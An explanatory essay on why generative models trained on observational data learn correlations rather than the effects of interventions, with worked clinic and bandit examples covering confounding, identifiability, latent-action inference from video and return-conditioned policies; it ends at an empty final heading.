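# Causal and correlational learning in generative models, and what intervention tests can show

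## Predicting from what is seen and from what is done

A statistical model that has learned correlations from data can predict one part of a situation from another, such as rain from open umbrellas in the street. A model that has learned causes can also predict what would happen if somebody changed a part, such as that closing the umbrellas would not affect the rain. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the umbrella example to show that probabilities estimated from observations do not reliably predict the results of actions.

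The distinction now matters in practice for generative models, which learn a probability distribution from data and produce new samples from it, such as text or video. Engineers use some of these models as learned simulators. They give the model a situation, have it generate what follows each of several possible actions, and pick the action with the best generated outcome. But much of the training data is observational, meaning it records what happened when nobody set the variable of interest from outside. Whatever led the people and machines in these records to act as they did often affected the outcome too.

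### What training rewards

*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a monograph on one large family of generative models, states the aim of training in general terms. The data come from an unknown distribution p_data. The network defines a distribution of its own, p_φ, where φ stands for its adjustable parameters, and training adjusts φ to bring p_φ close to p_data. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of

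log p_data(x) − log p_φ(x).

Only the right-hand term depends on φ, so minimizing the gap means maximizing the average log-probability of the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this is the old statistical method of maximum likelihood. A language model trained to predict each word from the words before it maximizes the same quantity, one word at a time.

That quantity does not depend on why an example came out as it did. A regularity raises the score by as much as it improves prediction. In another example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well. A model of national statistics would lose likelihood by ignoring the storks, although adding storks to a country would not raise its birth rate.

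Generative training has one advantage over classifier training. A classifier that separates pictures of waterbirds from pictures of landbirds can get most of them right from the background alone, but a model that has to reproduce the whole picture must learn the bird too. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this on a benchmark of such pictures in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. On the group of images where each method did worst, in which the usual link between bird and background fails, a standard classifier got 32.2% right and a classifier built from a generative model got 79.4%. The generative objective therefore makes a model learn features that a classifier may skip. However, the model also learns the background, and its training does not establish which of the two, if changed, would change the other. Making models larger does not settle this either. *When Bias Pretends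 to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious associations in training text lead language models to make confident errors that persist with scale.

### Setting a variable from outside

Defining a causal prediction requires a description of how the data come about, usually a structural causal model. This model lists the variables and gives, for each one, the rule by which its direct causes and chance determine its value. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which someone rolls two dice and records only their sum X and their difference Y. The dice are the chance part, and the rules are X = first + second and Y = first − second.

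An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. In the model, it replaces the rule for X with a constant x and leaves every other rule and the distribution of the random inputs unchanged. This replacement is called the "do-operator" and is written do(X = x). For example, let X be the sum of two dice and Y the difference between them. If an observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. If the observer instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero remains 1/6. In symbols, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

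Carrying out an intervention in the laboratory takes more care than writing one in the notation. Atmospheric pressure drives both barometer readings and storms, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without one causing the other. If an experimenter freely sets the barometer's dial by hand but bases the setting on the pressure, the dial and the storm will still correlate. The philosopher James Woodward, who discusses this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, concludes that a free act is not enough to count as an intervention. An intervention on X to test its effect on Y must override X's other causes, must not itself depend on anything that affects Y by another route, and must affect Y only through X. A placebo effect violates the last condition, since handing out the pill helps the patient whether or not the drug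 does anything.

The causal effect of X on Y is the average value of Y when an intervention sets X to one value, minus the average when it sets X to another.

### A drug that looks harmful

An invented clinic has 1,000 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The records then look like this.

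| | Got the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not get it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug helps in each row and appears to hurt in the total. The reason is that the doctors' habit has filled the drug column with severe cases. Write Z for severity, X for the drug (1 if the patient got it, 0 if not) and Y for recovery. The recovery rate among those who got the drug is an average over severity, weighted by how common each severity is among them:

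P(Y | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58

P(Y | X = 0) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72

Now suppose the clinic gives the drug to everyone. Severity no longer has any say in who gets it, so the patients on the drug are simply all the patients, half mild and half severe. What the drug does to a patient of given severity has not changed. One therefore keeps the recovery rates and replaces the weights:

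P(Y | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(Y | do(X = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

This is the adjustment formula. It predicts that 70% would recover if everyone got the drug and 60% if no one did. The causal effect is therefore a gain of 10 percentage points, even though the recovery rate in the records is 14 points lower among people who took the drug.

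A generative model trained perfectly on only the drug and recovery columns of these records would produce recoveries 58% of the time after "got the drug" and 72% of the time after "did not", so anyone who used it to choose a treatment would choose wrongly. Adding the severity column only partly solves this. Given both severity and treatment, the model ranks the treatments correctly. Given only "got the drug", it still produces recoveries 58% of the time, because a patient on the drug was probably a severe case and the model reflects that. To get 70% from it, the user has to supply severities in their population proportions and average the results.

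*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses the term "rung collapse" for a model learning P(Y | X) instead of P(Y | do(X)), and attributes it to a training loss that gives identical gradients for both. In the clinic example, the loss is lower for P(Y | X). The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. On the patients who got the drug, this loss averages 0.680 for a forecast of 58% and 0.713 for the causally correct forecast of 70%. Further training on these records would therefore pull a model that forecast 70% back towards 58%.

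In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) derives the adjustment formula from the assumption that Z influences both X and Y and that nothing else influences both, and points out that data on these three variables can neither confirm nor refute this assumption. The same table could have come from a different situation. Suppose the clinic assigned the drug by coin toss, and "severity" was measured a week later, after the drug had made it worse. Then 58% and 72% would be the true results of giving and withholding the drug, adjusting for severity would be a mistake, and the clinic should stop prescribing the drug.

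Records can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mostly on the basis of a symptom that occurs only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest, yet 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. Sometimes no adjustment is available. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic that reserves one of its two treatments for senior patients, none of whom recover. The treatment's recorded success rate is therefore zero, although 40% of all patients would recover if all received it. Knowing every patient's age would not reveal this, because no younger patient ever got that treatment. Giving it to younger patients lies outside the support of the data, which is the set of situations and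 actions that the records cover.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such questions in a hierarchy of three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing concern P(y | x), such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, or how likely a shopper is to buy floss given that they buy toothpaste. Questions about doing concern P(y | do(x)), such as what happens if a shop doubles its price. Pearl notes that sales figures from an earlier time when the price was doubled do not answer this unless market conditions are the same now as they were then. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen, such as whether a patient whose headache went away after taking an aspirin would have recovered without it. Answering a question at one level requires information from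 that level or a higher one. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that even an arbitrarily expressive neural network cannot in general predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

There is also a gap between predicting the effects of an action and imagining what a different action would have done in the same case. In the invented clinic, setting the treatment of severe cases gives 50% recovery with the drug and 40% without. These figures fit a drug that rescues one severe patient in ten and harms nobody. They fit equally well a drug that rescues five in ten and prevents the recovery of the four who would have got well without it. A trial that gives each patient one treatment cannot separate the two, because no one sees the same patient both with and without the drug. *WhatIf* (2026), which proposes a learned simulator for robot manipulation,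 proves more generally that two models can predict the same distribution of outcomes under every action and still differ on what changing the action would have done in an individual case. Knowing the distribution of outcomes under each action is enough to pick the action that is best on average.

Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions but leaves open what makes a relation causal. Under Woodward's interventionism, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. This account does not reduce causation to anything simpler, since the definition of an intervention already mentions causes, but experimenters can use it to decide what to look for.

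### Why acting changes the distribution

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. Every intervention on an action produces one. The joint distribution of the clinic's records is a product of three factors:

P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z),

that is, how common each severity is, how doctors prescribe, and how patients respond. The order to treat everyone replaces the middle factor and leaves the others alone. In the records 10% of all patients are mild cases on the drug and 40% are severe cases on the drug; after the order each group makes up 50%. Statistical learning theory guarantees that a model fitted to enough data will predict well on further data from the same distribution. As Schölkopf and colleagues observe, an intervention changes the joint distribution, and with that the guarantee lapses.

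Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much this can matter. They took a published simulator for a robot arm and 192 recorded movements, and put a margin of error around each prediction, wide enough to contain the true next state 90% of the time. Then they changed only how often each movement occurred. Small movements dominated the calibration data, which set the margin, and large ones, on which the simulator was less accurate, dominated the test data. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix of movements brought it back to about 91%. This was possible because every movement in the test also occurred in the calibration data. In a longer run, the new actions would also lead to new situations, and the first factor of the product would change too.

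A model trained on pooled court records to predict rearrest learns rates that depend on the services and bail rules in force when the records were made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that such a model becomes unreliable when those policies change, and cites the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that keep overstating risk after a reform has lowered it.

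A simulator can have a more serious problem than a change of weights, because the old link between action and situation may have kept the model from learning the action's effect at all. If the clinic's doctors had treated every severe case and no mild one, a model could ignore the drug column and predict recovery just as well from severity alone. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in robot data. In recordings of a task named Push-T, an expert pushes a block to a target position, so whenever the pusher is far from the block it moves towards it, and the action can be predicted from the picture. When the researchers altered the action in such situations, models trained on these recordings reacted less than they should. The models also did poorly on a task with the same physics in which the pusher has to stay clear of the block.

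A simulator with no action input is in an even weaker position because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, its predictions average over the behavior in the data. If the model also takes the action as an input, it learns P(outcome | situation, action), which is closer to what a planner needs but may still be the wrong number, as it was when the clinic's model had only the drug as input. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) sets up planning with a video generator this way, and assumes the conditions under which the learned quantity equals the result of setting the action. Under those conditions the action's effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it. In the clinic, the drug's effect was identifiable because the records included severity, severity was the only confounder,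 and doctors had given and withheld the drug in both groups.

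## Could the training data have taught the effect?

Before testing a model for causal knowledge, one can ask whether its training data could have taught it any. If not, a correct prediction of an action's effect must come from an assumption built into the model or from luck.

### Two clinics with one table

Without the severity column, the invented clinic's records show that 290 of the 1,000 patients took the drug and recovered, 210 took it and did not recover, 360 recovered without it, and 140 neither took it nor recovered.

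At least two structural causal models produce these numbers. In one, the clinic assigns the drug by coin toss, and patients recover with probability 0.58 on the drug and 0.72 off it. In the other, doctors decide who gets the drug based on severity, as in the original example, but nobody records the severity.

| | Recovery in the records, with and without the drug | Recovery if everyone or no one took it | Causal effect |
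|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 58%, 72% | 58%, 72% | −14 points |
| Hidden severity | 58%, 72% | 70%, 60% | +10 points |

These two models assign the same probability to every possible record, so their training losses are equal for any number of patients. Neither more patients nor a larger network would distinguish the models, because they agree on the four proportions that more patients would help estimate and a larger network might fit more closely. The order of events doesn't distinguish them either, since treatment comes before recovery in both.

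Other models also fit the table, including more extreme ones. If we know nothing about how the doctors chose whom to treat, all 500 untreated patients might have recovered on the drug, or none might have. The recovery rate with everyone treated could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 79%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no one treated could be anywhere from 36% to 86%. The drug's effect could then be anything from a loss of 57 percentage points to a gain of 43. The table rules out a few claims, such as a gain of 50 points, but it doesn't show whether the drug helps or harms.

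The drug's effect is therefore not identifiable from this table. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) explains why no method that uses only the observed distribution can recover it. Such a method receives the same input from both clinics, so to be right about both it would have to return two different answers to one input. Thomas directs the argument at the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a conjecture that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they and their data grow. Even if they do converge, they would arrive at the same picture for both clinics.

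### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. For a true structural causal model M, the level of doing "collapses" to the level of seeing if every model with the same observational probabilities as M also matches M on every intervention. Passive data would then be enough to determine the effects of all actions. Collapse between other levels is defined in the same way. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which a higher level collapses to a lower one have measure zero among all structural causal models. The usual summary, that the levels almost always stay distinct, uses "almost" in this sense. Models that collapse can still exist, just as a square contains lines even though a dart thrown at it at random has probability zero of landing exactly on a given one.

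*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, over the full class of models, an observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones. The interventional distributions, however, sometimes determine all the counterfactual ones. In a fully deterministic system, for instance, the results of all interventions settle every question about what would have happened otherwise.

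The theorem also applies only "without further assumptions", because it compares M with every other model that fits the data. Assumptions rule out some of these models, and if enough are ruled out, the rest may all imply the same effect. Assuming that nothing influenced both treatment and recovery would rule out the hidden-severity clinic and leave an effect of −14 points, but the drug-and-recovery records cannot confirm that assumption.

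Xia and colleagues show that the theorem applies to neural networks even though they can approximate any function. They define a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and random inputs. They prove that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model reproduces all of its observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities. The theorem still limits what the networks can learn from observations alone, so Xia and colleagues propose building a causal diagram into the model. The diagram shows which variables directly affect which, and which pairs share hidden causes. Given the diagram, their algorithm decides whether the data determine an effect and estimates it if they do.

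### How much information is missing

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures the gap between two levels in bits and constructs systems in which it is very large. In other systems the gap might be small, perhaps a single fact that could be guessed.

One of these systems has a root variable R, set by a fair coin, and two layers of m variables each. Every variable in layer A copies R. Every variable in layer B is 1 if R and all the A-variables linked to it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any of the m² possible links between the layers may be present or absent. In passive records, the variables are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half, whatever the links are. An intervention that sets one A-variable to 0 reveals its links, because the B-variables linked to it are then always 0, while the others are still 0 only half the time.

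With m = 10 there are 21 variables and 100 unknown links, so 2¹⁰⁰ different systems produce the same records. Emadi proves that if the links are random, a learner with any number of passive records has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all the single-variable interventions right. When estimating the probability that a given B-variable is 0 after a given A-variable is set to 0, the learner will be off by at least 0.25 on average, because the true value is either 1 or 0.5 and it can do no better than estimate 0.75 every time. Ten interventions, one on each A-variable, would reveal every link if each were repeated often enough to show the resulting probabilities. In general, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables.

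This is a worst case, and real variables seldom move exactly together. Emadi also works out how much the usual assumptions help. Two of these are that every combination of values has some chance of occurring and that the random inputs to different variables are independent. If both hold and the causal graph is known, the missing information shrinks to a constant, however large the system is. If both hold but the graph is unknown, the missing information can still grow roughly as n log n for n variables, even under "faithfulness", the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the graph. If variables share hidden causes, missing information proportional to n can remain even when the graph is known.

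### When passive records are enough

Random assignment is the simplest way to make the effect learnable from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe it as replacing the rule that determines the action with a source of randomness unrelated to every other variable. Apart from chance differences, treated and untreated patients then differ only in their treatment, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). A model can learn the effect passively from the records of a randomized trial that someone else ran. The probability of treatment can differ between patients, say 80% for severe cases and 20% for mild ones, as long as the records include whatever it depended on.

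Even without randomization, the adjustment formula gives the effect if the records contain every confounder, but it is hard to know whether they do.

Both routes also need coverage, meaning that the records must include each relevant action in each relevant situation. Coverage alone is not enough, because a clinic can give the drug to some patients and not others at every recorded level of severity and still choose between them based on something it never recorded.

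Knowledge of the structure can sometimes replace a missing confounder. Suppose that severity stays hidden, but that the drug is known to work only by suppressing an enzyme, which the clinic measures. The enzyme is low in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, whatever their severity, and nothing hidden affects both the enzyme and recovery. The records might then show these recovery rates:

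| | Enzyme low | Enzyme high |
|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 63% | 43% |
| Did not get it | 87% | 67% |

These rates reproduce the old totals, because 0.75 × 63% + 0.25 × 43% = 58% and 0.25 × 87% + 0.75 × 67% = 72%. Half the patients got the drug, so setting the enzyme low in everyone would give a recovery rate of 75%, the average of the first column, and setting it high would give 55%. Treating everyone makes the enzyme low in 75% of patients, so the predicted recovery rate is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 55% = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60%. These are the true figures, and the calculation used no record of severity. This method, called front-door adjustment, depends entirely on the assumptions about the enzyme, which had to come from biology.

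Knowing the form of the rules can also be enough. Ibeling and Icard cite linear systems with no hidden common causes and with noise that is not normally distributed, where passive data determine the whole model.

Assumptions of this kind are hard even to write down for a model of images, because nobody can draw a causal diagram over pixels. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) groups fine-grained variables into coarser ones, as a nutritionist might combine carbohydrates, fat and protein into calories. The method requires causal knowledge only at the coarser level, but somebody still has to supply it.

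### Is a simulator with an action input causal by construction?

Many learned simulators take a situation s and an action a and return the next situation. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that this design matches the interventional distribution P(next situation | do(a), s) "by construction". A language model would have to acquire this property in training.

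An action input alone cannot guarantee this, because training fits the simulator to P(next situation | a, s), the same kind of quantity that made the clinic model wrong when the drug was its only input. The two distributions agree if whoever chose the recorded actions did not use information that affects what happens next but is missing from the situation the simulator receives. Alaswad and colleagues in effect assume this when they write the action as a draw from π(a | s), which depends only on the situation and chance. They also caution that a simulator trained only on passive data may still learn spurious correlations.

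Suppose engineers train a driving simulator on silent dashboard video, with steering and braking as inputs. Drivers who hear a siren pull over, and a few seconds later an ambulance comes into view. In the recordings, pulling over predicts an ambulance and driving on predicts a clear road. A planner that uses this simulator to keep the road clear would choose never to pull over, even though the simulator has an action input and its predictions match the recordings perfectly.

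Some data do meet the condition, such as the log of a game-playing program that received exactly the same frames as the simulator and sometimes pressed buttons at random. Robot recordings are less certain to meet it, because a person steering a robot arm by remote control may be looking straight at the table and notice that a cup is full, which the recorded camera angle does not show.

Alaswad and colleagues turned the written rules of a game into an explicit simulator and trained agents in it. The agents won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from text won 11%. The simulator gives the true effects of actions, but only because it was built from the rules. A simulator fitted to recordings of play is not guaranteed to do so, and the experiment therefore does not settle whether training data could have taught the effect.

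### Learning from other people's experiments

A model trained on recordings may be able to learn more than correlations. The theorem depends on how the data were produced, and a passive learner may well receive the results of interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of an experiment are still experimental data for a learner that only reads about them. Text from the internet includes scientific articles and accounts of programmers changing one line to see whether a bug goes away, often with an explanation of why the change worked.

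Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could learn to experiment. Their simplest test used systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn. It was then told which variable to maximize and chose the best intervention. The learning agent never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's actions. In the training systems, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where E depended mainly on D.

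The agent ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. It also had to intervene during the test, because watching the system was not enough. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination of five before.

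Other tests showed that explanations can help models learn which feature matters. In a visual task, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape when the unusual color, shape and texture belonged to different objects. Another test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In the four worked episodes in its prompt, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could handle new episodes in which a third feature mattered, but only when the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

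These results are compatible with the theorem. The training data contained interventions and their outcomes, and the agent passively learned a procedure for finding effects. It then found the effects in each new system by running its own experiments during the test. A learned simulator that has to compare actions before anyone tries them cannot rely on such a procedure, so the effects themselves must be recoverable from its training data.

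The tests were also small. Lampinen and colleagues note that their systems had only a handful of variables, no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and that they selected the worked examples they gave Chinchilla by how well it performed with them. They expect training that includes acting to produce more robust strategies in general. Still, the study refutes the claim that passive training can never lead to successful causal behavior. For a given model, the question is which interventions its training data describe and whether the effect follows from them.

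### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Most video comes with no record of actions, so engineers who want to train a simulator on it often infer the actions from the pictures. *From Video to Control* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which has two stages. In the first, one network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, the "latent action". Another network receives the earlier frame and the code and is trained to reconstruct the later frame. In the second stage, engineers use a smaller set of recordings with known robot commands to link the codes to real controls.

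The hope is that a code too short to describe the whole later frame will describe what the agent did. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examines this mathematically for a simplified version in which both networks are linear. Each new frame is the old frame plus a change q caused by the agent and a change ε caused by everything else. If these changes are uncorrelated with the old frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whatever caused them. In simulations with an eight-dimensional action, the code captured the agent's action first when other agents' effects were half as strong as the agent's. When they were twice as strong, the code captured those effects first, and no code length excluded them.

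Expert demonstrations also cause a problem, as they did in the Push-T recordings. The reconstructing network can predict the expert's action from the earlier frame, so the code can omit it. Zhang and colleagues found that the more predictable the recorded behavior was, the less information the code contained about the action. More varied behavior helps, and so does labeling some of the data with true actions. With labels on only 1% of the data, the code recovered the action even when other agents' effects were strong.

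In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for the linear case that the best reconstruction always requires a code that depends on the next state of the background, because the reconstructing network can get information about that state only from the code. They also tested a published nonlinear system on robot video, using pairs of recordings in which two different robots made the same movement. They computed the code from an earlier frame showing robot 1 and a later frame showing robot 2, then used it to reconstruct the next frame starting from robot 1. A code containing only the action should have produced robot 1 after the movement. The output looked like robot 2, so the code contained part of the picture it was meant to help predict. On a standard scale of image similarity, the match to robot 1's true next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than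 in ordinary reconstruction, while the match to robot 2's next frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than in ordinary reconstruction of robot 2.

Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the codes represent actions, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also concludes. It is better evidence if a code stays the same when only the camera or the background changes. Lee and colleagues show that training can encourage this stability, either by adding some action labels or by requiring a code taken from one version of a scene to work in another version with a different background. Both methods kept the codes stable in a small nonlinear test, and in further experiments methods of this kind improved control of simulated bodies in front of distracting backgrounds.

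Without such remedies, a planner that searches over these codes may select changes that no action can bring about. For example, if the code for a street scene includes a traffic light turning green, the planner can select a green light. The remedies do not remove confounding, however. Lee and colleagues assume that the recorded agent's actions did not depend on the background, given the agent's own state. A driver who pulls over for a siren violates that assumption, so a simulator trained on perfectly recovered driving actions could still predict that continuing to drive keeps the ambulance away.

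## When a model acts on its own predictions

The driving simulator in the previous section failed because the recorded drivers had heard sirens that the video left out. Hidden information of this kind also causes problems when engineers use a predictive model, rather than a simulator, to choose actions. They train the model on recordings of an expert, have it predict the expert's next action, and carry out that prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail badly even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. After producing an action, the model predicts what comes next as if the expert had chosen that action for the expert's own reasons.

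### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Θ is the box that holds the prize, A is the box opened, and O is the result, +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog.

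A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both predictions are correct. If the model observes the expert opening box 1, it should be certain that the prize is there:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from its 50–50 prediction of the expert's choice and gets "box 1". This choice joins the history, and the model predicts the result exactly as before. Because box 1 is open, it infers that the prize is there and predicts success with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had sampled "box 2", although the true chance of success is one half in either case.

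The correct calculation treats the opening as an intervention. The prize's location had no influence on the choice, so the choice cannot reveal the location, and Θ keeps its original probabilities:

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(O = +1 | Θ = θ, A = 1) · P(Θ = θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is the clinic's adjustment formula with the prize's location in place of severity, and it likewise depends on knowing the causal order.

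### The term an intervention removes

After an action a and a result o, there are two ways to update the probability of each possible value θ of the hidden factor. The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Who chose the action | Updated probability of θ |
|---|---|
| The expert, who knew θ | P(θ \| a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a \| θ) · P(o \| θ, a) |
| The model, which did not | P(θ \| do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o \| θ, a) |

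Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. The result o counts as evidence about θ in both rows.

The second example shows how badly the extra term can mislead a model. A player repeatedly picks one of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert gives arm 3 a 20% chance of being the best, then tries it and wins nothing. With the extra term, which treats the model's own choice as evidence, arm 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each other arm, so its chance of being the best rises to 33% despite the loss. Without the term,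 the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and its chance falls to 8%.

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for 20 rounds each. Treating actions as evidence led two of the three runs to settle on a wrong arm, and one of them chose it in 19 of the 20 rounds. Treating actions as interventions made early choices more varied, and in the last five rounds all three runs picked the best arm almost every time.

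The remedy is therefore to treat the model's own outputs as interventions and everything from outside as evidence. This is equivalent to Thompson sampling, an established method for balancing trying new options against using good ones. At each step, the agent samples a value of θ from its current probabilities, does what the expert would do if that value were true, and updates those probabilities only on the result.

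### Teaching a model the difference

The second formula requires separate terms for the expert, the hidden factor and the results. A trained network usually provides only one function from the history to the next symbol, so it has no separate term to delete. Ortega and colleagues propose building the distinction into training instead. The network works on many tasks without seeing θ, while an expert who sees θ is available.

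The network learns to predict results from a "factual" signal, the usual loss on what happened, and actions from a "counterfactual" signal. It predicts the expert's action, then samples and carries out its own. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss is minus the log-probability that the network gave to the expert's choice. Only the network's own action enters the history. In the box problem, the network would find a frog half the time, and ordinary training on results would teach it to give a frog probability one half. These histories resemble data from a randomized trial, because the network's actions can depend on θ only through results already in the history.

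This scheme needs an expert available to consult, because recordings are not a substitute. Eventually the network samples an action that differs from the recorded one, and the recording does not show what would have followed. Another recording might begin with the network's action, but its expert may have faced a different θ. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

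The error vanishes if the model's input includes the hidden factor before it acts, because conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction. The error is small if the observations nearly reveal the factor, as when a camera image shows which task a robot faces. It is worst when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information.

### Asking for a result

Engineers can also steer a predictive model by specifying the result they want. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, learns from recordings labelled with the total reward, or return, that followed each step. An engineer then enters a high return and carries out the actions the model predicts would go with that return.

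Suppose a safe choice always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each option half the time. Then

P(gamble | return = 10) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

In the recordings, everyone who got a return of 10 had gambled. A model asked for actions that went with a return of 10 will therefore always gamble, however many recordings it is trained on. It will earn 3 on average, although the safe choice would earn 5.

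Unlike the clinic's records, these recordings accurately show what each choice does. Averaging the returns after each choice would show that the gamble is worse. The mistake comes from conditioning on the result, which discards the 70% of gambles that failed. Ortega and colleagues consider this the same kind of delusion as the one in the box problem. Conditioning on a chosen goal gives the model false information about a hidden factor, here whether the gamble is about to pay off.

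In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved that a policy of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a recording reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their method, ESPER, groups recordings so that knowing a recording's group does not help to predict the environment's responses, then labels each recording with its group's average return. In the invented example, the gambles would be labelled 3 and the safe choices 5, so asking for the highest available label would select the safe choice.

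They tested both approaches on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The ordinary return-conditioned model scored at most 0.57 out of 1, and ESPER scored 0.81. Training the ordinary model on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its score.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) changes the target in another way. It conditions each step on the highest remaining return found in the data from the current state, so that a policy can combine good parts of different recordings. In the example, that target would still be 10, so this change alone does not protect against luck.

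*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that copying the actions from successful attempts cannot lower the success rate if success is a yes-or-no outcome and is what the user really wants. The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by its success rate and divided by the overall success rate, so actions that succeed more often than average become more likely. But the gain can be tiny. If a model starts out equally likely to choose either of two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

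The danger comes from replacing the true goal with a high threshold, such as "a return of at least 10". Russo simulated 99 volatile options that averaged 0.5 and one steady option that averaged 0.9. Moderately high thresholds helped pick out the steady option, but very high ones favored the volatile options and made the policy worse than before. Russo also gives a way to keep the true goal, by labeling each attempt a success with probability proportional to its return. In the invented example, safe choices would count as successes half the time and gambles 30% of the time. One round of imitation would raise the share of safe choices from 50% to 62.5%, and five rounds, each with fresh attempts, would raise it to 93%.

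### Training on the model's own attempts

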